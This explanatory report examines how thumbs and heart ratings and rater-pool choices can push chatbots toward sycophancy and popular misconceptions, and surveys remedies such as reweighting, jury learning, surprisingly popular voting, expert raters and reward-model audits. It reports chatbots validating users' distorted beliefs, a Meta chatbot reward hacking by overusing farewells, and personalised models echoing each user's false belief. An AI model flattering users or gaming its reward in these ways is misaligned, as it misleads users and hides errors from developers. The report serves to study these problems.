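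The researchers acknowledge two further limits. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to the whole conversation, so a user may have approved of something other than the distortion. The same user might also have approved even more of a more accurate answer. If users had noticed the distortion and disliked it, the ratings should have shown this, and they didn't, but the data do not establish that users prefer distortion. Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

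#### Which beliefs the chatbot confirmed

In a separate random sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, about one in 1,300 had severe potential for reality distortion, and about one in 2,100 contained signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief. In the conversations with moderate or severe potential, Claude validated what the user already thought more often than it made things up, which it seldom did.

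Many of these beliefs were personal. The most common subject was what another person secretly thought or felt, and the severe cases included stories of persecution and claims to be a prophet. Few other raters could share one user's belief that a particular colleague was spying on them, so such cases resemble sycophancy more than a popular misconception. But factual claims about the world were also a frequent subject, and the ratings have the same weakness in both cases, because users who hold a false belief can't report it as false.

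The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm rose during the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The researchers could not determine why it rose. Users may have become more willing to discuss sensitive subjects, or different people may have begun to leave ratings. Better models may also produce fewer obvious failures, so complaints about those make up less of the feedback. If that is the reason, thumbs data will become a poorer guide to error as chatbots improve, because the remaining mistakes will be ones users don't notice.

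#### A preference model that neither helped nor hurt

Developers combine ratings with other data, so high approval in raw ratings may not carry over into training. The researchers therefore tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, similar to those it uses to train Claude. They used a language model to generate 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 that most readily drew out harmful answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and the preference model selected the answer it scored highest from groups of increasing size.

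Stronger selection with the preference model hardly changed the share of answers that supported distorted beliefs or undue reliance on the chatbot. So the model didn't favor these answers as strongly as the thumbs data might suggest, but it didn't select against them either. If a chatbot already gives too many such answers, training on this signal alone would leave their share roughly unchanged.

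The average also conceals cases where the preference model clearly favoured one side. In one example, an overwhelmed user who has not eaten asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". The model gave 0.84 to an answer that ordered the user to eat and then return to work, and −0.14 to one that gave nearly the same advice but left the decision to the user. Neither answer is false, and a reasonable person might prefer the first. The test pooled examples like this with cases of factual distortion, so it is only weak evidence about how preference models treat misinformation. The language model that classified the answers was also inconsistent, which could have obscured a real effect.

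### Training on hearts at Meta

The evidence from Meta is better for identifying cause and effect. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to a reward for predicted heart reactions, then randomly assigned users to them. Any consistent difference between the groups should therefore come from that reward.

They chose hearts partly because hearts were linked to loyalty. If the share of messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher on a user's first day, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For the same difference in thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down they were 7% lower. These are correlations, and someone who already likes a product may both leave hearts and come back.

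All three versions gave a weight of 0.7 to helpfulness and 0.3 to safety. Each answered at least a million prompts in the live test:

| Weight on hearts | Rise in rate of hearts | Fall in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 9.7% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 28% | 16% | 2.8% |

The rises are relative to a very low starting point, with hearts going from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages at the highest weight. The smaller rise is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. Still, the results leave little doubt that training a chatbot on one-bit reactions from ordinary users can increase how many of them it receives.

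Users often left a heart as they ended a pleasant conversation, so messages containing the word "bye" were twice as likely as an average message to receive one. The reward model learned this association, and the chatbot began saying goodbye more often. In one conversation, the version with the highest weight answered a user's gibberish with repeated farewells. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

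A farewell had accompanied satisfaction without causing it. A false claim could spread in the same way if it appeared in answers people liked for other reasons.

Han and colleagues found visible reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its reward, only at the highest weight. But the use of "bye" had already nearly tripled at the lower weight, while hearts rose by less than 10%. Someone reading a sample of conversations could easily miss a word that appears in one message out of 50. A false medical claim that grew from 0.7% to 2% of the answers on its subject would be at least as hard to spot, and a developer would have to suspect that particular claim before counting it.

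The live test did not measure factual accuracy, so the effect of the hearts reward on the chatbot's truthfulness is unknown. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people seldom leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Removing such examples from its training data barely helped. This finding is relevant to corrections because a correct answer about antibiotics can similarly disappoint a user who hoped for a cure and learns that there isn't one.

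Han and colleagues used the same reward model to score the answers of ten successive chatbots to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts when real users talked to those chatbots. The researchers suggest that developers could use such a score to stop releases that would please users less, provided they also check factuality, helpfulness and safety. A developer who relied on predicted approval alone might block a version whose main change was to correct more of its users' mistakes.

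### When users learn from the chatbot they rate

People use chatbots to find things out, so a chatbot can change its raters' beliefs, which this report has so far treated as fixed. Someone who reads that antibiotics cure colds may come to believe it, and then approve the claim when the next version repeats it.

The earlier example, in which T is the true answer about antibiotics and F the false one, can be extended to several rounds. Believers again supply 60% of the ratings, the chatbot starts by giving F 10% of the time, and the optimisation pressure is 5. Everyone now rates equally often, so believers are also 60% of the users. After each round of training, everyone reads one answer, and a tenth of those who read an answer that contradicts their belief adopt it. The next round continues from the latest model:

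| Round | Users who believe F when they rate | F after training | Users who believe F after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 58% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 94% | 63% |
| 3 | 63% | 99.8% | 67% |

The first round leaves the number of users who believe the false answer F almost unchanged, because the chatbot misleads nearly as many users as it corrects. By the second round it rarely gives the true answer, so nearly all the users who change their minds come to believe F. A developer who collected ratings in the third round would find stronger support for F than before and might take it as fresh confirmation, although some of the raters had learned F from the chatbot.

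In this simple model, the loop strengthens whichever belief the ratings favour, so it can also spread the truth. If only 27% of users believed F at the start, the first round would nearly eliminate F from the answers, and the share of users who believed it would fall to about 24%.

#### How random errors can become a shared belief

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that a loop of this kind can create a shared error where none existed. In its mathematical model, one chatbot and *N* − 1 people estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps receiving new measurements with random errors and combines them with the chatbot's current estimate. The chatbot combines the estimates of all the people.

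The people treat the chatbot as an independent source, although its estimate is partly made of their own earlier opinions. They therefore count the same evidence repeatedly. Let λ₁ be the weight that the chatbot gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the chatbot's. One unit of confidence from the chatbot adds λ₂ to each person's confidence, and the *N* − 1 people together then return

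(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

to the chatbot. If this product is below 1, the echo fades, and everyone's estimate approaches the truth as measurements accumulate. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate. Errors in the earliest measurements then become fixed, and the group grows ever more certain of a wrong estimate. With 100 people and one chatbot, it is enough for both weights to be slightly above 0.1.

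Nobody in this model starts with a false belief, and the measurement errors are independent. In an ordinary poll these errors would cancel out, but here the loop turns them into one error that everyone shares. A developer therefore can't assume that a pool's random errors will stay random.

The theorem counts an estimate as false if it settles anywhere other than exactly on the true value, so the group could be confidently wrong by only a tiny amount. The people in the model also never look anything up. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking counteracts convergence on a false belief, as does any knowledge a chatbot acquires independently of its users. They add that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger, which makes the threshold harder to reach than the formula implies.

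A simulation also tested the idea, using a hundred copies of a small language model to stand in for people. They repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that summarised the group's own opinions. On all four topics, which came from a debating forum, the group converged towards one extreme. Because the topics were matters of opinion, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, the simulation doesn't show that the group converged on a false belief.

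A study of WildChat, a public record of about 838,000 conversations on a website that gave access to OpenAI's models, measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. On its main measure, the trend in diversity turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. That would fit a loop in which each version learns from its users and then narrows their ideas.

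Other results were mixed. Over the whole period, diversity on these subjects fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six measures showed a loss of diversity, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers describe the evidence as early-stage and say they aren't sure why the drops occurred. Opinion can also become less diverse and more accurate at the same time, as it would if every user learned that antibiotics do not cure colds.

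#### An experiment with people on both sides

Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied how a small bias passed from people to an AI system and then to other people in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Fifty participants each saw 100 sets of 12 faces for half a second per set and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

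The researchers then trained an image classifier on these 5,000 judgments. It labeled 65% of new sets "more sad". A classifier trained on the correct answers was 96% accurate, so the exaggeration came from the human labels.

Random mistakes in the labels made the exaggeration worse. When the researchers used accurate labels and switched 3% of them to "more sad", the classifier reproduced a bias of three percentage points. When they used random labels with the same slight bias, it chose "more sad" every time, because if labels contain no information about the faces, the best prediction is always the more common label. Careless raters can therefore hide the real pattern and make a model rely more heavily on whatever small bias the raters share.

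A new group of people then judged each set of faces, saw the classifier's answer, and could change their own. Before working with the classifier, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. As they worked with it, they absorbed its bias and applied it to new faces. The answers they gave before seeing the classifier's averaged 56.3% "more sad" and reached 61.4% in the final block of trials.

Chains of only people did not amplify the bias. When participants worked with the classifier but believed it was a person, their bias increased less than when they knew it was an AI system. The classifier's exaggerated answers and people's trust in AI both seem to have contributed to the amplification. Glickman and Sharot also found that an accurate AI system improved people's judgments, so the feedback loop can be beneficial too.

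This experiment is the best evidence that errors can pass from people to a model and on to other people, but it involved a quick visual judgment and an image classifier, not a factual belief and a chatbot. People can't look up the average mood of 12 faces the way they can look up what antibiotics do. Nobody trained a second classifier on the newly biased participants' judgments, so the experiment also did not show whether the error would have kept growing.

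#### Whether corrections change beliefs

How quickly a false belief spreads through such a loop depends partly on whether users believe a chatbot's corrections. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports a test with 300 people who spoke English, German or Chinese. For each false statement on an academic subject, they rated its accuracy, read a chatbot's answer to a student who had mentioned it, and rated it again. The researchers disguised the purpose of the test by asking participants to list useful search terms from the answer.

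Some participants read answers that plainly called the statement false. Others read answers that only hinted at a problem, that agreed first and hinted afterwards, or that simply agreed. Among English and German speakers, only the plain refutations reliably moved beliefs in the right direction. Even then, fewer than half of the later ratings called the false statement inaccurate:

| Language of participants | After indirect correction | After plain refutation |
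|---|---|---|
| English | 28.7% | 46.7% |
| German | 28.6% | 43.8% |

Unlike the other participants, Chinese speakers significantly improved their beliefs only when answers agreed first and hinted afterwards. The researchers did not establish why, and the Chinese speakers also had more education, so the difference may not be due to language.

Many readers may have missed the correction, which took up two or three lines in answers to requests of this kind that averaged about 47 lines. Across seven models and five languages, only about 65% of the answers to such requests corrected the statement at all, and many of those did so indirectly.

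These results may not apply to popular misconceptions. Few people have strong feelings about obscure academic claims, but someone who has taken antibiotics for every cold since childhood may resist even a plain refutation. However, a short answer to a direct question about antibiotics would be much easier to notice than two lines in a long list of study resources. Unlike ordinary users, the participants were also paid to read attentively.

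The study points to a problem with using ratings to repair the loop. Users may give a thumbs-up to an answer without noticing that it corrects them, and so keep their false belief. Laboratory studies also find that people rate agreeable answers more highly, so ratings may favour the gentle corrections that did least to change English and German speakers' minds. No one has yet compared how users rate each kind of correction with how much it changes their beliefs.

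### What developers disclose about thumbs data

OpenAI is the most explicit of the three companies about using thumbs ratings in a mainstream product. In its account of the April 2025 update, OpenAI did not promise to stop using the ratings for training, and still called user feedback critical to its decisions.

Anthropic says that giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down shares the whole conversation with the company, and it has published findings from those conversations. *Who's in Charge?* warns of bad incentives if developers train preference models on such feedback, but does not say whether Claude's training includes it. Han and colleagues give the most technical detail, including the weight of each reward, but their work concerns hearts instead of thumbs and experimental versions of Meta's assistant. Meta later used predicted thumbs-up to select training examples for its chat characters.

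These accounts date from 2025 and early 2026, and the companies may have changed their practices since. None of them specifies how many thumbs ratings are used to train a current model, how much weight they get, or whether popular misconceptions became more common after the company used the ratings. An outsider who found a false claim about antibiotics in a chatbot's answers therefore could not trace it to the ratings.

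Users do not always know what the buttons are for. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) reports that participants testing feedback designs readily chose the thumbs to report an unhelpful or irrelevant answer. For problems that seemed more serious, such as a potentially harmful answer, some looked for another way to report it, especially if they thought the buttons only recorded a vote. A user who realised that a chatbot had given dangerous advice about antibiotics might do the same, and the thumbs data would then not include the complaint.

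## Choosing raters and combining their ratings

To reduce the effect of raters' false beliefs on the ratings, a developer can choose different raters, give some ratings more weight than others, or ask raters an additional question. Researchers designed several of these remedies to give neglected groups more influence, which is a different goal from finding out what is true.

### Quotas and reweighting

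A quota fixes how many raters come from each group before anyone rates. Reweighting corrects the proportions afterwards by giving more weight to ratings from under-represented groups and less to the rest.

In the running example, people who believe F, the claim that antibiotics cure colds, are 40% of users but leave 36 of the 60 ratings. To correct for this, the developer multiplies each believer's rating by two-thirds and every other rating by 1.5, so that believers count for 24 ratings and the others for 36. Suppose again that raters approve the answer that matches their own belief 90% of the time and the other answer 30% of the time. The weighting then lowers F's approval rate from 66% to 54% and raises the approval rate of T, the correct answer, from 54% to 66%. At an optimisation pressure of 5, a chatbot that gave F 10% of the time before training gives it about 0.9% of the time afterwards,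 compared with 58% without the weighting. The weighting also makes the data slightly noisier, because the 60 unequally weighted ratings provide about as much information as 51 equally weighted ones.

Reweighting works this well only if the developer knows which raters believe F, and thumbs data don't show that. Demographic weights can be a very poor substitute. Suppose half of the users are older and half younger, and 50% of the older users and 30% of the younger ones believe F. If believers of any age rate 2.25 times as often as other users, they again supply 60% of the ratings. Weighting the two age groups equally lowers that share only to 59.2%, because nearly all of the imbalance is within each age group. The developer could instead ask all the raters, and a random sample of users, what they think antibiotics do. This would work even if the developer didn't know the right answer, but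 nobody could run such a survey for every subject that users bring up.

Even perfect weights only reproduce the opinion of the population, so F would still win if most users believed it. Reweighting can also do harm when raters know more than users, as in the earlier example of a pool with many graduates.

Quotas are more useful against under-representation. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on the choices of two groups with different tastes, both simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were the same size, the reward model predicted one group's choices correctly 70.4% of the time. This fell to 48.8% when the other group was twice as large and to 42%, worse than guessing, when it was ten times as large. A quota would prevent that, but if the smaller group differed from the larger one in believing F, the quota would give that error more influence.

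### Jury learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets developers decide whose judgments a model should follow. The system first learns to predict how each rater would label a new text, using the text, the rater's identity and the groups the rater belongs to. Training minimises the average squared difference between predicted and actual labels. The developer then specifies a jury, for example twelve people with a certain mix of gender, ethnicity and politics. The system fills the seats at random with matching raters and averages their predicted labels. It does this for 100 juries, and the verdict is the median of the 100 averages.

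The researchers tested the system on social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that makes the same prediction for everyone. For Black raters, whose ratings the standard model predicted especially badly, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given only each rater's demographic groups had an average error of 0.81, so the full system had learned a good deal about individuals beyond their demographics. When 16 moderators of online communities designed their own juries, an average of 13.6% of the verdicts changed.

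Jury learning can therefore correct under-representation without new ratings. Whether it also corrects a factual error depends on who is on the jury. In the five-rater example, a jury of D and E would judge answers about antibiotics correctly and a jury of A, B and C would not, but the system would predict both juries' judgements equally well. A developer could fill the jury with pharmacists if enough of them had rated answers and the dataset recorded their occupation, but this would rely on outside knowledge about who understands medicines. Taking a median protects the verdict against bad predictions for a few jurors, but Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that it works less well against errors that affect most of them.

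### Predicting a range of scores

An ordinary reward model gives each answer one score, which hides disagreement among raters. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model trained on comparisons ranks answers by their average probability of beating the alternatives, a voting rule called the Borda count. The Borda count ignores how much an answer matters to each rater. In their example, a chatbot advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students. Training on the majority's preferences removes information that a poorer minority badly needs.

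Their alternative predicts a range of scores for each answer. In one version, the model estimates a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. For each comparison in which answer A beat answer B, training minimises

−ln Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that a score drawn from A's range is higher than one drawn from B's.

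The researchers trained this model on Anthropic's public comparisons, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They then calculated *r*², the share of the variation in scores due to differences between answers rather than hidden differences in how people judged them. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when they mixed the two. The lower figure reflected the conflict between the two standards, even though the model had been given no information about it. The same method might show that raters are divided about antibiotics, but it could not show whether they differ in taste or some of them are mistaken.

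Developers can also avoid answers that some raters would strongly dislike by scoring each answer at the bottom 1% of its range. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. The standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. A cautious model that predicted ranges did so 13.4% of the time, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness was only two percentage points lower. But on the question about colds, some raters strongly dislike T and others strongly dislike F, so a cautious model might favour an answer that annoys nobody, such as advice to rest and drink plenty of fluids. That answer would not tell the user whether antibiotics work.

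Developers can't estimate both the mean and the spread of raters' scores from thumbs ratings alone. Suppose that raters give a thumbs-up whenever their score for an answer is above 0, and that 69% do so. The scores could have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, or a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. If the developer also learns that 50% of the scores are above 1, only the second pair fits. Comparisons alone can't determine both values either, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged.

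*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proved that two such thresholds are enough. In its tests, existing reward models or language models supplied the extra labels. For one model trained on MultiPref, the labels raised accuracy on a standard benchmark from 71.7% to between 78.4% and 82.1%. On another benchmark, two versions of the method scored 56.3% and 58.2%, below the ordinary model's 59.3%. A chatbot company could replace the two thumbs with three buttons, for bad, acceptable and good, to collect similar labels from people and learn more about how divided its users are.

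### MaxMin training and personalised models

Chakraborty and colleagues' remedy for neglected minorities is to train the chatbot for whichever group it currently serves worst. Their method first sorts raters into groups by their choices and trains a separate reward model for each group. It then looks for the chatbot that maximises

(lowest average reward of any group) − (1/*k*) × KL divergence,

where *k* and the KL divergence have the same meanings as before.

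When one group was ten times as large as the other, a chatbot trained in the ordinary way beat the original model 55.1% of the time by the larger group's standards, but only 45.1% of the time by the smaller group's. MaxMin training raised these win rates to 57.5% and 60.0%. The figures are rough because GPT-4 judged the answers to just 50 test prompts. The method can please both groups when their wishes are compatible. In a smaller experiment, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones, and the chatbot learned to write short, positive reviews. The method couldn't please both groups if one wanted the chatbot to say that antibiotics cure colds and the other wanted it to say that they don't.

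Personalised models go further and adapt to each user. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, describes several methods, one of which splits the reward into two parts:

reward = quality that everyone values + fit to this particular user.

Gârbacea reports that personalised models do 15–30% better than ordinary ones on LaMP, a benchmark for personalisation. People would understandably like a model that remembers whether they prefer formulas or analogies.

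The running example shows what could happen if these methods treated a factual belief as a preference. In the table, the chatbot starts by giving F 10% of the time, *k* is 5, and believers and other users ask and rate equally often. MaxMin training has sorted the raters by their belief about antibiotics, and the personalised model has learned what each user believes.

| Share of answers that assert F | Believers are 60% of users | Believers are 40% | Believers are 5% |
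|---|---|---|---|
| One reward for everybody | 58% | 0.9% | under 0.001% |
| MaxMin training | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Personalised model | 60% | 40% | 5% |

MaxMin training gives F half the time, even if only one user in 20 believes it, because any other split would leave one group worse off. The personalised model tells nearly all believers that antibiotics cure colds, and nearly everyone else that they don't. This is sycophancy, but it would score well on a measure of how well the model fits its users.

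These are worst cases. A real system would probably sort raters by broader habits than one medical belief, and it would balance each group's reward across many questions. But the same calculation explains why the methods protect minorities well when the disagreement is about values. They stop a majority from outvoting a smaller group, and they can't distinguish ratings based on that group's values from ratings based on a mistake.

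Gârbacea recognises the danger of filter bubbles, in which people see only views like their own, and proposes "bounded personalization", which adapts to individuals within safety limits that apply to everyone. A developer could include factual accuracy in those limits, so that a user's profile affected the style of an answer about antibiotics but not its content. The developer would then have to define accuracy, and if it used pooled ratings to do so, a false belief held by most raters would become part of the limits.

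### The "surprisingly popular" answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a method that can sometimes identify a correct minority without an answer key. Each person gives an answer and forecasts how others will answer. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people gave than the average forecast predicted.

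The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose that 60% of people say yes in the actual world, and that 90% would say yes in a world where Philadelphia really was the capital. The majority says yes in both worlds, so the majority answer can't distinguish between them. If people know these two percentages but not which world they live in, they will predict that between 60% and 90% of people say yes. The actual share is 60%, so "yes" is less popular than predicted and "no" is surprisingly popular.

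Asking people how confident they are would not work as well. The researchers prove this with idealised versions of two questions, the one about Philadelphia and one about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. Everyone in the example reasons perfectly from what they know:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
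| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average forecast of the share who say yes | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence levels are identical for the two questions, so no method that uses only those could get both right. The forecasts differ because shared background knowledge leads people to expect many yes votes for Philadelphia and far fewer for Columbia.

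Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where most forecasts were close to an even split and so rarely changed the result.

Later tests were less encouraging. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, used it to predict sports results and elections:

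| Event and participants | Majority vote correct | Surprisingly popular answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Football, everyone | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Football, best scorers on a knowledge test | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| Elections, everyone | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| Elections, self-declared experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| Elections, best scorers on a knowledge test | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Basketball, mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

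Most of the differences are small, and nobody in the crowd can already know the result of a future event, as they could a settled fact. Still, the method did better than a majority vote among people with tested knowledge and worse among people who only claimed to be experts.

#### Asking raters about antibiotics

Suppose 60% of raters say antibiotics cure colds and, on average, forecast that 85% of raters will agree with them. The other 40% know this is a common myth and forecast that 70% will believe it. The average forecast across all raters is 79%, above the actual 60%, so the method picks the correct answer. But if the informed raters assumed the facts were common knowledge, they might forecast that only 30% would believe the myth. If believers forecast 60%, the average would be 48%, below the actual 60%, and the method would pick the false answer. The method works only if the forecasts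 reflect how common the misconception is.

People tend to expect others to agree with them, which psychologists call the false-consensus effect. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) explains that this can be rational, because a person's own answer is some evidence of how others will answer. On the Philadelphia question, those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. Informed people may know that they are a minority on antibiotics too, since public health campaigns have discussed the misconception for years, but this report describes no test of that.

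A thumbs button cannot collect the forecast, or even a clear answer to the factual question. A developer could ask paid raters both questions directly, which would take a little more of their time. Asking the public would be riskier, since someone who wanted a claim to win could enter a falsely low forecast for it. Prelec and colleagues suggest rewarding people for accurate forecasts and honest answers, which would be difficult with anonymous users.

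Ranking several answers is harder. A full forecast would have to cover every possible order, and four answers have 24. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) therefore develops versions that ask for simpler forecasts. Surprisingly popular voting may have no benefit when machine judges replace people. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) found that it did no better than a majority vote among language models, and suggests this is because the models have weaker systematic biases than people do. That explanation may not hold for every task, since Kohli found strongly correlated errors among nine machine judges.

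### Expert raters

According to PsyPost, Seung called the surprisingly popular method "elitist" because it is used to identify people with expert knowledge, but democratic because nobody decides in advance who the experts are. A developer can also explicitly recruit experts.

Choosing people by tested knowledge can improve accuracy. In Rutchick and colleagues' football study, the majority vote of the people who scored best on a knowledge test was correct about five percentage points more often than the majority vote of all participants. The researchers tested knowledge instead of asking people about it, which matters given how the self-declared experts did on elections. *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation* describes an app that measured people's accuracy on training images, so that researchers could keep the best performers, give their judgments more weight, or do both.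 It also cites evidence that combining decisions from multiple experts is useful.

It is less clear how much experts would improve ratings of chatbots, because MultiPref has no answer key to test its experts against. But a panel of pharmacists would almost certainly be more accurate than the public about whether antibiotics cure colds.

Experts are expensive. Gordon and colleagues paid moderators, whom they described as relatively scarce, $40 for a survey that took 30 to 45 minutes. That is $53 to $80 an hour, several times what Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers earned. Each expert also covers only a narrow range of subjects. Most of the conversations in Petrova and colleagues' evaluation were not about medicine, so doctors would have no special knowledge of them. Sending experts only the questions on which ordinary raters disagree would save money but would still miss the most widespread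 misconceptions.

Experts can also share errors. Prelec and colleagues asked art professionals whether works were worth more than $30,000. For a $100,000 piece, the average professional had a 30% chance of answering correctly, but the majority of the panel was right only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and sensibly leaned towards a low price when unsure, but voting counted that shared knowledge once per person. The surprisingly popular method compensated by accepting a high price once about 25% of the panel voted for it.

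Doctors and pharmacists also learn from similar courses and textbooks, so hiring more of them may not correct a mistake in what they were taught. Experts don't always agree, either. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which three professional fact-checkers all agreed on only half of the web pages they assessed. A developer would still have to decide how to handle the rest.

### Pluralism and expertise

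Pluralists argue that a chatbot should reflect the variety of its users. Gârbacea points out that a model trained on averaged preferences serves an "average user" who may not exist. Choosing how to combine preferences is itself a value judgment, and companies make it for billions of people without consulting them.

Chua and colleagues' study in Malaysia shows that picking a single winner can hide majority support for other answers. For each prompt, participants judged three candidate answers, labelled A, B and C. If only the best-supported answer counted, A would win 57 prompts, B 36 and C 14. But A had majority support on 79 prompts, B on 80 and C on 73. C would win so few prompts only because it was so often someone's second acceptable answer.

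The case for pluralism is convincing for tone, detail and contested values, but not for factual errors such as the claim that antibiotics cure colds. Chua and colleagues accept that a less popular answer is not always valid and that a single approval score cannot show whether it is. They also asked participants to justify each judgment in writing, which would give a developer reasons to check.

Deferring to experts on factual questions is easy to justify because they are more likely to know the answer. It need not override anyone's values, since a patient who learns from a pharmacist that antibiotics don't work on colds can still decide how to treat the cold.

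One objection to using experts as raters is that they have their own tastes. A doctor may reward a long, cautious answer that most patients would find hard to read. The developer also chooses the experts, and Gordon and colleagues warn that a company could use a chosen jury to avoid blame for its own decisions. A developer can partly address both concerns by publishing how it chose the panel and by asking experts only whether the claims in an answer are true, while a broader pool judges whether the answer is clear and considerate.

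Dividing the work this way requires someone to decide which questions have a single correct answer. Both 1957 and 1963 are defensible dates for Malaysia's independence, for example, even though the question seems to have only one answer. Experts would probably make this decision better than a general pool, too. Historians would presumably accept both dates and explain the difference, while pharmacists would accept only one answer on whether antibiotics work against colds.

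## Checking ratings against evidence from outside the pool

If none of the raters knows a fact, no method of choosing or weighting them can supply it, so someone has to look it up. That is easy for the question about colds, but a developer with millions of ratings has to decide which ones to check and how to change training when they are wrong.

### Gold questions about known misconceptions

A gold question is one with an independently established answer, placed among ordinary rating tasks to test the raters. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) requires that the answer be sufficiently certain and that the question look like the other tasks. Raters who can spot the gold questions could answer those carefully and rush the rest.

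Gold questions on everyday matters catch careless raters but not misinformed ones. All five raters in the earlier example would pass such a test, although A, B and C misjudged every answer about antibiotics. Suppose the developer establishes the truth about just two of the antibiotics answers, one true and one false, and holds those two fixed in Dawid and Skene's method. The correct solution then makes the ratings over 100 times more probable than the wrong one does. Without those two gold questions, the wrong solution made the ratings about a million times more probable than the correct one did. The developer would still have to run the calculation from both starting points, because a run that begins with the majority's verdicts can get stuck there.

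A developer needs a list of misconceptions to write such questions. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes one possible source, EduFrameTrap, a benchmark of 3,240 test items built from 360 families of misconceptions in mathematics, computer science, economics and the natural sciences. A developer would have to add health questions. Contested questions don't belong on the list. For example, if 1957 were the only accepted date for Malaysia's independence, the test would penalise people who knew the case for 1963.

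A developer can't easily insert gold questions into thumbs feedback, because users decide what to ask. The developer could instead search the rated conversations for answers that make a claim from the list, and compare the approval rates of the true and false versions.

### Auditing the reward model

A developer can also test the reward model directly by checking whether it scores a false answer above a true one. Suppose the developer takes 200 popular misconceptions, writes a neutral question about each, and adds a true answer and a false one matched for length, tone and confidence. The reward model prefers the false answer on 60 of the 200 questions, or 30%. The 95% margin of error is

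1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200) ≈ 0.064,

so the rate for questions of this kind probably lies between 24% and 36%. Halving the margin would take 800 questions. Results for a single subject are much less certain. If ten of the questions concern medicines and the model fails three of them, the plausible range runs from about 11% to 60%.

The audit should record the size of each reward gap as well as its direction, because a small gap does little harm under mild training. It should also use several wordings of each answer, as Shapira and colleagues did when they compared 64 answers on each side. If the developer trained the chatbot with KTO and has no reward model to test, the audit can compare how much training raised or lowered the probability of each answer.

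The margin of error accounts only for random sampling error. It does not account for misconceptions missing from the list or for mistakes in the reference answers. A developer who believed that antibiotics cure colds, for example, would enter the false answer as the true one. A 30% failure rate on popular misconceptions also does not mean that the chatbot will be wrong 30% of the time in ordinary use, where most questions involve no misconception.

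*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark, includes a ready-made version of the test. It has 475 factual prompts, mostly from real conversations, each paired with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. A reward model passes on a prompt if it scores the accurate answer highest, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. The model with the best overall score passed on 84.6% of the factual prompts, with a margin of error of about three points.

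That score can't rule out a learned misconception. The team produced some of the inaccurate answers by instructing a model to make subtle mistakes, which may not be ones people commonly make. The answer key came from two language models, and the team kept an answer only if both labeled it the same way. If both models had learned the same misconception, the key would contain it, although the researchers' spot checks might have caught some cases.

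### Judging truth separately from liking

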